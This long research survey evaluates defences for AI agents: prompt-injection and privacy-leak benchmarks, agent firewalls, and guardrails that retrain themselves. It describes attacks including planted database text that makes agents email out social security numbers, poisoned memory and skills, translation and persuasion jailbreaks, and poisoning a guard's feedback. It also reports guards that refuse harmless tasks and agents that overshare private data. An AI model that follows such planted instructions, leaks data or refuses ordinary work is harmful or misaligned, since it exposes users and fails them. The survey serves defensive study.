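In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the attacks before they tried the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against this in 2024. They intended others to add new attacks to AgentDojo, because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack. Many later papers still used its standard attack message. Li and colleagues did too, but they focused on slightly older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on that message. A newer model's low score may therefore partly reflect this training.

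Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other either. LlamaFirewall's attack success rate on AgentDojo, 1.75%, is lower than Task Shield's 2.1%, but the rates without a defense were 17.6% in the LlamaFirewall study and 47.7% in the Task Shield study. Agent-Sentry's 94.3% is instead the share of otherwise successful attacks that it blocked. If it blocked the same share of the attacks that succeed against GPT-4o on AgentDyn, the attack success rate would be about 2.2%. Baselines can differ even for the same model on the same benchmark. Unguarded GPT-4o completed about 84% of harmless tasks, averaged across AgentDojo's four task groups, in tests by Costa and colleagues, but 71% in tests by Jia and colleagues.

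The choice of benchmark can affect results more than the choice of guard. Attacks against Meta SecAlign succeed 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a defence made of two simple filters, one for the data an agent sends to a tool and one for what comes back. This defence had the lowest attack success rate, or a rate of zero, on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and ASB. The paper also reports bugs and flawed measures of success in these benchmarks, and calls for stronger benchmarks. PromptGuard and MELON also did well against fixed attacks, but attackers who knew how the two defences worked later defeated both.

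## Benchmark tests against leaks of private data

AgentDojo counts a leak only if an attacker wanted the data and got it. But an agent can also leak data without an attacker, by including information in an ordinary message that the recipient shouldn't have. The leak may also happen in a step that nobody reads, while the answer the user sees looks fine. A test for leaks therefore has to record where each piece of data goes and have a standard for which destinations are wrong.

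### The routes out of an application

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes seven channels through which an application can leak private data. The table applies them to an invented case in which Nadia's assistant arranges a business trip with help from a second agent that handles travel.

| Channel | Example of a leak | Does a filter on the final answer see it? |
|---|---|---|
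| Final answer | A trip summary for Nadia's team includes her passport number | Yes |
| Message between agents | The assistant sends the travel agent her whole profile | No |
| Tool argument | A hotel search mentions her diagnosis | No |
| Tool result | A booking site returns her private trips along with her business ones | No |
| Shared memory | The travel agent stores her passport number, and a later task reads it | No |
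| Log | The software records the agent's reasoning about her health | No |
| Stored file | The saved itinerary contains her card number | No |

Web addresses that contain private data don't have their own row because they can belong to two of these channels. An address that the assistant opens is a tool argument, while a link or image in its reply is part of the final answer, where a filter will catch the leak only if it inspects links.

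### When sharing is proper

Most of the recent benchmarks base their standard on contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. This theory holds that a flow of information is proper only if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a physician to see but not a bank's loan officer. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes.

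Suppose Nadia's assistant books her a flight through the travel agent. The airline needs her date of birth to issue the ticket, so the assistant can properly send it, provided the travel agent uses it only for the booking. Sending her diagnosis would be improper, even though the sender, the recipient and the person are the same. If her condition affects the trip, the hotel only needs to know that she needs a step-free room. If the travel agent passes her date of birth to an advertiser, that flow is also improper, because the recipient and the terms have changed.

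A list of sensitive data types isn't enough to make these distinctions. *PrivacyFlow* criticises AgentDAM, an earlier benchmark for web agents, for counting any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who receives it.

### Leaks without an attacker

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office tasks with no attacker. Each task involves applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar, filled with invented data. A hidden "contract" lists the protected items and the people who should not receive them. To draw it up, a language model judged each item from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept the item only if all three objected to sharing it. The contract was also checked against the text of a privacy law. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to update a hiring manager about a candidate, and the agent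 includes a background-check record that the manager didn't need.

Guo and colleagues ran the benchmark's 936 tasks on 12 combinations of model and agent software. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent toolkit. All 12 combinations completed at least 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not mean a low leak rate. The leak rate also depended on the software. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Running each task five times raised the lowest rate from 32.5% to 46.0%.

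Agents leaked data that looks sensitive less often than other data. On average they leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

These rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates. The study did not test any guardrails.

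### What scanners catch

The commonest defence is a scanner that looks for secrets and personal data in text before it leaves. A full version works in four steps:

1. Software searches for known secrets and fixed formats, such as the digit groups of a social security number. For card numbers, it can also verify the built-in checksum.
2. A language tool marks names, addresses and other personal details.
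3. A language model judges whether the text discloses private facts in other words.
4. The software masks what it found or blocks the message.

Many products stop after the second step. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a similar detector to score their benchmark and tested it on 1,000 labelled passages. Searching for unique planted markers found 8% of leaks. Adding formats and personal details raised this to 18%, and adding the third step, a language-model judge, raised it to 93.4%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless passages.

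Pattern matching did so badly because the agents mostly paraphrased. An agent might write that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code, or that an account holds more than a certain sum instead of giving the exact balance. Neither statement has a format to search for. Encoded data gets past patterns for a similar reason, and Glukhov and colleagues argued that even a capable judge can't reliably recognise an encoding it doesn't know. Patterns also raise false alarms, for instance when a support ticket's number looks like a social security number.

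The 18% figure doesn't apply to every kind of secret. A paraphrase still reveals a patient's diagnosis, but a thief needs the exact characters of a password. Pattern matching will therefore be more useful to a company that mainly worries about passwords and access keys, unless someone encodes them.

### Final answers and internal steps in AgentLeak

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, half of them without an attacker. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 private fields, but the task needs only three. Pairs of experts decided which fields were necessary. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first with one agent and then with a coordinator and a worker. After they excluded failed runs, 4,979 pairs of runs remained.

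| Setup and channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| One agent, final answer | 43.2% |
| Two agents, final answer | 27.2% |
| Two agents, messages between them | 68.8% |
| Two agents, shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents, any of these three | 68.9% |

Dividing the work led to fewer leaks in the final answers but exposed more data overall. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but an internal channel leaked. The abstract incorrectly gives this figure as the share of violations that checks on the output alone miss. Such checks would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked at all, so the finding is stronger than the abstract suggests.

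The benchmark applies data minimisation, the principle that each component should receive only the data its task requires, so it counts every unnecessary field that one agent sends another as an internal leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that such a leak breaks a policy and raises the risk of a later breach, but does not show that any outsider saw the data. Nadia may not mind if both agents belong to her company and it deletes their messages, but she probably would if the travel agent belonged to another firm. Leaks through tool arguments are more serious because the arguments often go to outside services. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, the models put private data into a tool argument in between 62% and 86% of scenarios.

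Attackers made little difference. Messages between agents leaked private data in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. These figures contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that attacks cause the high overall rate. Most of the exposure comes from agents that routinely pass on everything they have.

To compare defences, the researchers used a smaller set of attack-free scenarios, chosen to provoke leaks.

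| Defence | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The output sanitiser almost eliminated leaks from answers but did not reduce leaks in other messages, because it never received them. The comparison gives no task-completion rates, so the filters' effect on task completion is unknown. *MAS-Guard* supports the result with newer models. In its tests on AgentLeak with GPT-5.6-Terra, the leak rate was 23.4% with a filter that trims irrelevant material from replies and 23.1% with no guard.

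One remedy is to filter the internal channels as well. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that masked unneeded fields in agents' messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. For a hospital, the added privacy is worth the lower completion rate. However, the prototype, like *MAS-Guard*'s charters, relied on the benchmark's own list of permitted fields. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, the researchers stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and completion fell to between 35% and 65%.

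### Theft through several agents in OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) study an attack that steals data by email. A coordinating agent passes work to a database agent and an email agent. The database has a public table and a private one, which holds employees' social security numbers and is open only to privileged users. The attacker can't access the private table but can get text into the public one. When a privileged user later asks an ordinary question, the database agent reads that text while working with the user's permissions.

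Access control doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the request comes from someone who is allowed to see the data. A filter on the reply may not help either, since the user can receive a correct answer while the agent sends the data out in an email.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials per model, using ten planted texts in two versions, five user questions and three database sizes. They counted a theft only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address. The table shows the average number of user queries per successful theft, with the range across database sizes.

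| Model | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 for the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

The planted text also disrupted ordinary work. With the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the users' questions fell from 98% to about 64%.

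Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record depended on the setup. In a variant without the email agent, where the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table, it failed once every 78 to 500 queries. It did much worse as a coordinator when GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, failing once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model reworded the planted instruction before passing it on, so it no longer looked suspicious to the coordinator. A guard that reads only messages between agents could miss the attack for the same reason, so it is worth checking the original tool result too.

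Naik and colleagues warn that even one theft per 500 queries could expose a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that each employee makes one query a day, and that every query comes from a privileged user and reads the planted text, so exposure would probably take longer at a real company. The study tested no defences. Newer models may also resist better. In OmniLeak, the *MAS-Guard* researchers' reconstruction of this test, GPT-5.6-Terra did, but Grok-4.3 did not.

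### Firewalls between agents

An agent can't leak data that it never received. In the simplest form of data minimisation, a language model judges whether the task needs each item in the user's records, and software then passes the item on in full or withholds it. This works for Nadia's diagnosis but is clumsy for her home address, because the travel agent needs to know only roughly where she lives.

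Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, add a middle option, in which the address becomes "departing from the Paris area". Their design protects an assistant that negotiates with another company's agent:

1. The assistant requests data from the user's records.
2. A data firewall passes, generalises or removes each item. It is a language model that sees only the records and a fixed set of rules for the subject, such as travel.
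3. The assistant writes to the outside agent, which replies in ordinary language.
4. A language firewall, also a language model, converts the reply into a form with fixed fields, such as price per night.
5. Ordinary code removes any field or value that the form doesn't allow and replaces free text, such as hotel names, with labels like "hotel_3".
6. The assistant reads only the completed form.

The form has no field for flattery, urgency or a request for medical records, so these never reach the assistant. The outside agent can't manipulate the data firewall either, because the firewall never receives the agent's messages.

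Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 in every role, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. Attacks that tried to manipulate the assistant's actions fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. For travel, the researchers also tested each firewall alone:

| Firewalls | Successful privacy attacks | Parts of the task completed |
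|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Data firewall | 29.3% | 98.8% |
| Language firewall | 20.7% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 95.6% |

GPT-5's completion rate fell by about one percentage point and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by nearly four. The other two models' rates rose, perhaps because their input contained less irrelevant text.

In a comparison on some of the travel attacks, 67.3% succeeded against a filter that passes or withholds whole items, and 5.5% succeeded against the two firewalls. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the firewalls' ability to generalise data. That makes sense for data that the task partly needs. But 64.6% of attacks on data unrelated to the task also succeeded against the simple filter, which should have withheld that data, so some of the difference must come from poor judgements of relevance by the version of the filter they tested.

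Most of the remaining privacy failures involved too much detail, such as naming rock climbing and scuba diving where "high-risk activities" would have been enough. Several generalised facts can also identify a person when combined. The data firewall also has no information about why the assistant is requesting an item. Its travel rules turn an exact age into "adult", which is fine for comparing hotels, but an airline needs Nadia's date of birth. ConVerse scores the quality of travel plans, so it may not show how often such rules would block an actual purchase. The form is also harder to design for open-ended work, such as writing code, where most of the content is free text.

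### RTBAS: tracking what influenced a tool call

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, leave doubtful cases to the user. Like FIDES, RTBAS labels data by trust and confidentiality, but it tries to work out which data matters for each step:

1. The developer labels the parts of each tool result and sets a policy for each tool.
2. Before the agent acts, a screener picks out the earlier passages that are relevant to the next step. The screener is either a language model or a small network that uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly each passage influences a model's output.
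3. Software combines the labels of those passages into one label, at least as strict as any of them.
4. It hides every passage with a stricter label, and the agent proposes a tool call from what remains.
5. If the tool's policy doesn't allow the combined label, the software asks the user.
6. The result of the call inherits the combined label, so private data stays private in later steps.

If the screener overlooks a private passage, the software normally hides it, so the mistake may harm the task but doesn't leak the data. This protection depends on precise labels. Suppose Nadia's date of birth and diagnosis are both labeled "private". If the screener selects her date of birth for a booking, the combined label is "private" and her diagnosis remains visible too. Separate labels for identity and health data would prevent this. When Zhong and colleagues tested such categories, the language-model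 screener identified exactly the right set for 70% of tool calls.

One test of RTBAS used 37 tasks without an attacker, covering payments, flights and shopping. With the language-model screener, RTBAS asked the user for confirmation unnecessarily in 3 tasks and failed to ask in 4 where it should have. A system that asks before every tool call asked unnecessarily in 11, and one that hides all private data failed to ask in 19. The numbers are small, and RTBAS's designers wrote and labelled the tasks themselves.

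On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Compared with an undefended agent, task completion fell by 10% without attacks and by less than 1% under attack. The tests had no user to approve doubtful calls, so RTBAS skipped them all. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22%, because many of them require the agent to act on what it reads on untrusted websites. RTBAS also roughly doubled the running time and cost of the banking tasks.

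Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that enforce rules outside the model, including RTBAS, and concluded that most of them control actions well but handle data theft and side channels poorly. They describe RTBAS's treatment of indirect flows as partly heuristic because it uses a model to determine what is relevant.

Its usefulness also depends heavily on the user. The version with the language-model screener completed 83% of the 37 privacy tasks when the user approved every request and 40% when the user refused them all. Hiding all private data without asking the user resulted in 35% completion.

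## Experiments with guardrails that learn from their failures

Most of the guards described so far did not change during testing. Once an attacker finds a message that gets past such a guard, similar messages keep working until someone fixes it. AegisLLM's test with new jailbreaks suggested that a few dozen labelled examples might be enough to fix a guard, and other groups have tried to automate more of the repair process.

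A repair can change any of four parts of a guard. The prompts and written policy specify what a language model should allow. Action rules are patterns that ordinary software compares with each tool call. A memory holds notes on past attacks, which the guard looks up when a similar request arrives. Weights are the numbers that determine a trained classifier's verdicts. People can read a policy, a rule or a note and delete a bad one. Weights are harder to correct, because a bad training example changes many of them slightly.

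### Retraining a classifier

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind, instead of trying to build a guard that resists them all. They had a language model write 1,000 variations on the jailbreaks seen from each attack strategy, then retrained a classifier on these and on harmless queries. After the defender had seen one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for those strategies and by 93.6% for unseen variants of them. Refusals of harmless queries rose slightly. Another version, which blocked jailbreaks with automatically written text patterns, also did well on the strategies it had seen, but its performance dropped much more than the classifier's on the variants.

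Rapid response depends on somebody noticing that a jailbreak has succeeded. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate this step. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service assistant, and built their guard on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. It works as follows:

1. The classifier labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and in doing so converts it into a list of numbers.
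2. Software measures how far this list lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data.
3. If even the nearer average is further away than a threshold, the software treats the prompt as unfamiliar. The best threshold was one that 99% of training prompts fall below.
4. An unfamiliar prompt triggers a retraining step, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

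The second step uses the Mahalanobis distance, √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*f* − *μ*)), where *f* is the prompt's list of numbers, *μ* is the average for the class, and *Σ* describes how the training prompts spread out around their class averages. A gap between *f* and *μ* counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little.

Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten published types and 954 ordinary prompts. It recognised 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 96.1%, reported in the paper as "96%". The guard then needed a median of two retraining steps (range 2 to 38) to reach its best performance against a new type of attack. Each step used a single prompt. Llama Guard needed a median of four steps under the same procedure. After retraining, AdaptiveGuard's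 F1 score for telling safe from unsafe ordinary prompts was about 85%, within 0.4 points of where it started.

Two steps is fast, but many of these attacks wrap every request in the same template, so a guard can learn most of what it needs from one example. Attacks that encode or translate the request took longer to learn. One of the ten types translates harmful requests into Zulu. A guard could stop all of these by blocking everything in Zulu, but it would then also turn away Zulu-speaking customers. A test on ordinary prompts like those in the training data would not detect this problem.

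Yang and colleagues retrained the guard only on real jailbreaks, but in use it would also retrain on harmless prompts that it had flagged by mistake. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, then by the precision formula given earlier, only about 3% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. A company would have to find and remove the harmless ones before retraining, or the guard would learn to block them.

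The researchers also trained one copy of the guard on all ten attacks in sequence. It stopped every test prompt of each type, and they conclude that it remembers earlier attacks. But they tested it on each type just after it had learned that type, so the result does not show whether it could still recognise the first attack after learning the tenth.

### A memory that includes what to allow

A guard that stores only attacks tends to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records in each note both what to block and what to allow. For example, one note covers requests that use a persuasive story to get information about weapons. Under this note, the guard blocks requests for operational detail in fictional or research scenarios, but allows similar-sounding requests such as brainstorming safety protocols. *Membrane* organises its notes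 by the attacker's strategy, so a note about weapons can also help against the same strategy applied to fraud.

The memory grows in five steps:

1. The system receives a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it.
2. A reviewer model judges whether the guard handled each correctly.
3. A planning model decides whether to create, update or delete a note, or do nothing.
4. A writing model drafts the note.
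5. Ordinary code rejects notes that have the wrong format, duplicate others or exceed the memory's capacity.

When a new request arrives, software retrieves the most similar notes. One model call discards those that do not apply, and a second call decides whether to allow the request.

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful agent task with a harmless counterpart. They disguised the harmful tasks with six jailbreak methods. The table gives the range of results across the six methods.

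| Guard | Harmful tasks allowed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0–100% | 0% |
| GuardAgent | 8.5–35.8% | 52.3–53.4% |
| AGrail | 26.7–55.7% | 27.8–32.4% |
| Membrane | 0.9–53.2% | 7.4–14.0% |

AGrail, which revises its safety checks while in use, refused at least twice as many harmless tasks as Membrane with every jailbreak method. Much of Membrane's advantage seems to come from its two-sided notes. When the researchers removed the conditions for blocking and allowing, its refusals of harmless AgentHarm tasks rose from 6.3% to 20.5%. Membrane still let through more than 40% of the harmful tasks with three of the six jailbreak methods. Its memory was frozen during this test.

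In a separate experiment on live learning, Choi and colleagues built the memory from five jailbreak methods, then sent the guard a stream of requests that used the sixth. The guard decided on each request before the system could learn from it. On AgentHarm, the hardest method was rewriting requests to be persuasive. Against it, the guard allowed 73.9% of harmful tasks without learning and 34.5% by the end of the stream with learning.

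This test is better evidence of adaptation than AegisLLM's because it includes a baseline without learning and scores the guard only on requests it has not yet learned from. The setting is still easy, however. Half of the requests were attacks, so the guard had far more attacks to learn from than it would in ordinary traffic. Each attack also came with a harmless counterpart from the test data, which a deployed system would have to write itself.

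### Access rules learned from normal use

AgentGuardian learns from runs in which nothing goes wrong. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, record an agent's tool calls during a trial period and turn them into limits:

1. Software maps which tools the agent used and in what order. Any order that does not appear on the map is forbidden.
2. It groups similar inputs to each tool, along with details such as their length and the time of day.
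3. For each group, it sets numerical limits and drafts a text pattern that the inputs match.
4. A language model merges the drafts into a shorter set of patterns.
5. When the agent is in use, the guard checks each call against the map, the limits and the patterns, and raises an alert or stops the agent if the call doesn't fit.

If Nadia's assistant had sent mail only to addresses at her company during the trial, the learned pattern might allow only those addresses. This would stop the stranger from stealing invoices, but it would also block Nadia's first message to a new customer.

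AgentGuardian tested its guard on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, the guard learned its rules from 60 harmless requests and was then tested on 40 others and 10 violations. It caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless requests, or 10%. Another six harmless requests failed because the agent's model invented a file or chose an irrelevant tool, which the guard also flagged. The paper counts these six separately. With them included, 14 of the 80 harmless requests, or 17.5%, failed for the user.

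Twenty violations are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, and some were hardly attacks. One example gives a malformed email address and another asks for research from the year 2028. The patterns also need plenty of data. With only ten examples, the pattern for the file-writing tool accepted almost any text. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot reliably separate harmless from hostile instructions in free text.

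An example in the paper shows why somebody should read the learned rules before using them. One rule lets a research agent read a text file in any folder, provided the path has no spaces, although according to the caption it restricts reading to text files in two folders. The rule's pattern has three alternatives, and the third accepts any such path, so the folder limits in the first two have no effect.

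### How HARD repairs an agent's defences

HARD, which *Beyond Handcrafted Security* introduced in August 2026, revises a written policy and a set of action rules together. The policy is text that the agent's model reads with its other instructions. The action rules form a gate, which compares the name and arguments of each tool call with known dangerous patterns before the call runs. The repair cycle has five steps:

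1. The agent attempts a set of attack tasks, and a judge model scores whether each attack succeeded.
2. Software collects the runs in which the attack succeeded, including the tool calls and the judge's explanation.
3. A language model called the router assigns each failed run to the policy or the gate. It chooses the gate if a rule could recognise the harmful tool call without blocking much else, and the policy if the failure depends on intent or authority. Doubtful cases go to the policy.
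4. Another language model revises the part responsible, working through the failures in batches of eight. For the policy, it rewrites the whole text and tries to merge specific rules into general principles. For the gate, it only adds rules.
5. Software installs the revised parts, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose a stranger's message leads Nadia's assistant to forward her invoices. If the receiving address belongs to a known malicious site, the router could send the failure to the gate, which would block that destination. If the address looks ordinary, the policy should be changed instead, for example by adding a principle that a message cannot authorise the assistant to share her files.

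The paper describes each revision as the smallest change that fixes the failures. The published procedure relies on instructions to achieve this, such as telling the policy reviser to find the smallest set of general principles, and does not measure the size of the change.

Two of the paper's examples show why HARD needs both gate rules and a policy. In one, someone asked the agent to list programs that run with special privileges and presented the request as a security audit. After one round of learning, a gate rule blocked the command, but the revised policy let it through. The reviser had added an exception for authorised audits, and the agent accepted the claim that this was one. In the other, someone asked for a software package that would steal cloud passwords. The new policy led the agent to refuse, but the new gate rule missed the code because it matched only a narrower pattern.

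### Results on four kinds of attack

HARD's developers tested it on a benchmark from *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that runs agents in working software environments. Three of HARD's five developers also helped build the benchmark. The tests covered direct injection, indirect injection, poisoned memory and poisoned skills. In a poisoned-memory attack, the agent's long-term notes already contain a hostile instruction. In a poisoned-skill attack, an add-on that the agent has installed contains a hostile instruction or code.

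For each kind of attack, HARD learned from half of the tasks, and the researchers tested it on the other half. They compared it with three handcrafted defences: OpenClaw Shield, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for HARD. The table shows both as attack success rates in percent, and its other columns come from the paper's own table.

| Attack | No defence | Best handcrafted defence | HARD, paper's table | HARD, paper's text |
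|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3 | 36.1 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Indirect injection | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Poisoned skills | 60.5 | 39.5 | 7.4 | 10.2 |

The two sets of figures probably differ because they come from different runs. The main text describes averages over four repeats, while the appendix describes a single pass. All four figures in the text fit four repeats (for example, 51 successes in 332 attempts at direct injection), and three of the four in the table fit a single pass (for example, 10 successes in 83 attempts). No corrected version appears to have been published since August 13, 2026. The disagreement matters most for poisoned memory, where one figure is twice the other, but HARD does far better than the handcrafted defences in both sets.

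HARD also helped the agent finish the user's task during some attacks. In the table, the completion score under attack rose from 57.8% to 85.9% with poisoned memory and from 49.3% to 95.1% with poisoned skills. But it fell from 24.2% to 17.8% with indirect injection, the attack on Nadia's mailbox. HARD's benefit is least clear here, because the unprotected agent already resisted about 80% of these attacks and the extra protection came with less completed work.

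### Attacks that change in response

The gains were much smaller when the attacks were not fixed in advance. In one adaptive test of direct injection, an attacking model kept the same goal but revised its request in response to the agent's behaviour and a judge's feedback. The strongest version it found succeeded in 26.5% of cases against HARD, 30.1% against ClawKeeper, the best handcrafted defence, and 36.1% against the undefended agent. HARD therefore prevented about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about four fifths in the static test of direct injection.

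The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 tasks, which would mean HARD beat ClawKeeper by only three tasks. The other two handcrafted defences did worse than no defence, another sign that small differences here may be noise. The 26.5% figure is also not a worst case, because the attacker learned from the agent's responses without reading the revised policy and rules, and its attacks worked less often on the undefended agent than the static attacks did.

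A second adaptive test spread a harmful goal over several requests that each looked reasonable. The attack success rate was 30.9% with no defence, 24.1% with the best handcrafted defence, 12.1% with HARD, and 4.8% with a version of HARD that revised only the policy.

### Learning the examples instead of the attack

The most likely reason that adding a gate made HARD worse is that the gate overfitted to attacks it had already seen. In the test with several requests, a version with only a gate grew from 0 to 97 rules over five rounds. Its attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks it had learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5%, or by about two tasks, on unseen ones. Peng and colleagues' text patterns had the same weakness two years earlier.

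The gate can also limit what the policy learns. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* suggests that when the router sends easily recognised failures to the gate, the policy has fewer examples to learn general principles from. In one attack, the agent received a disguised form of a command that HARD's gate would normally have blocked. None of the gate's 18 rules matched, and the policy did not stop the agent either. The policy that had learned without a gate included a principle about disguised commands, and the agent using it refused.

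The main safeguard against this is a held-out test on attacks that played no part in learning. Without one, the 97 rules would have looked like a success. The held-out attacks also need to differ in kind from the ones already seen. HARD's static tests used new tasks but the same four kinds of attack, each learned separately. Choi and colleagues instead built Membrane's memory from one jailbreak method and tested it on another, where it kept 87–88% of the F1 score it reached on the first.

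### Refusals that grow with each lesson

As a guard learns what to block, it can also refuse more harmless requests. In Membrane's live test, these refusals increased in 11 of the 12 streams. With the persuasive attack on AgentHarm, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0% while the guard was learning to stop the attack. Those tasks are written to resemble attacks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Choi and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile because the guard started out too permissive, but their streams end after a few hundred requests and don't show whether refusals would level off.

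In the most extreme case, a revision nearly stopped the agent from doing its job. HARD's developers tried four models as the router and reviser for poisoned-memory attacks, with these results in percent:

| Model making the revisions | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 63.9 | 57.8 | 88.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.9 | 85.9 | 94.7 |
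| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7 | 85.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13.5 | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 94.9 |

GPT-5.5's revisions cut the attack success rate by about two thirds, but the agent then completed only 7.2% of user tasks when its memory contained hostile text. The usual check would not have revealed this problem, because the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

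The way HARD selects runs to learn from may have contributed. The paper formally describes the system as also learning from runs in which the agent served the user badly, but according to the appendix, it selects only runs in which an attack succeeded. A run in which the agent refused everything would then count as a success, and the reviser would never receive it. Membrane does get this feedback, because it also corrects its notes when the guard wrongly refuses one of its harmless counterparts. Peng and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, setting their retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

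### Feedback that an attacker can influence

An attacker may try to corrupt what a guard learns so that it misses later attacks or refuses honest users. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting 1% of the training data in a rapid-response system could make the retrained classifier wrongly flag up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. This is a practical concern because, they report, Anthropic uses rapid response in the safeguards for some of its models.

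Membrane held up better in its developers' own tests. They first simulated an attacker who could influence its feedback but not see inside the system. With false notes equal to 20% of the memory's initial lessons, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write notes directly into the memory raised these refusals to 32.1% but still didn't get many more harmful requests through. The notes are only advice to the guard's model, which probably limits the damage. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt.

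Their remedy was to record where each note came from and give unreviewed notes a tenth of the normal weight. The injected notes then never reached the guard, and refusals returned to 10.8%. But a genuine lesson from a new attack also starts out unreviewed, so the guard could hardly use it until somebody approved it. That delay, which the experiment did not measure, would take away some of the speed that makes live learning attractive.

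In AgentGuardian, Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the agent during the trial period. If somebody did, the guard would learn the attack as normal behaviour. The researchers suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, which would catch a single odd request more easily than one an attacker repeats every day.

None of these experiments tested human review before release. HARD installs each revision automatically, whether or not it is an improvement, while MAS-Guard's optimiser first tests its proposed changes on separate examples. A similar check for HARD would have rejected GPT-5.5's revisions if it measured task completion under attack as well as blocked attacks. The check would also need new attacks from time to time, because a system that keeps choosing revisions by their score on one test will eventually overfit to that test too.

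## Tests by attackers who know the defence

The model that attacked HARD could revise its requests, but it had not read HARD's rules. A determined attacker often can read a guardrail's rules, because many guardrails are open-source or described in papers. Anyone can install a copy, practise against it in private and send only the message that worked. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Most guardrails have no key, so they have to work even against an attacker who knows everything about them.

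Research on image classifiers showed why defences should be tested by attackers who know them. Leading conferences published defences against doctored images, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image-classifier defences were a decade ago, because most reuse old attacks or run generic ones without adapting them.

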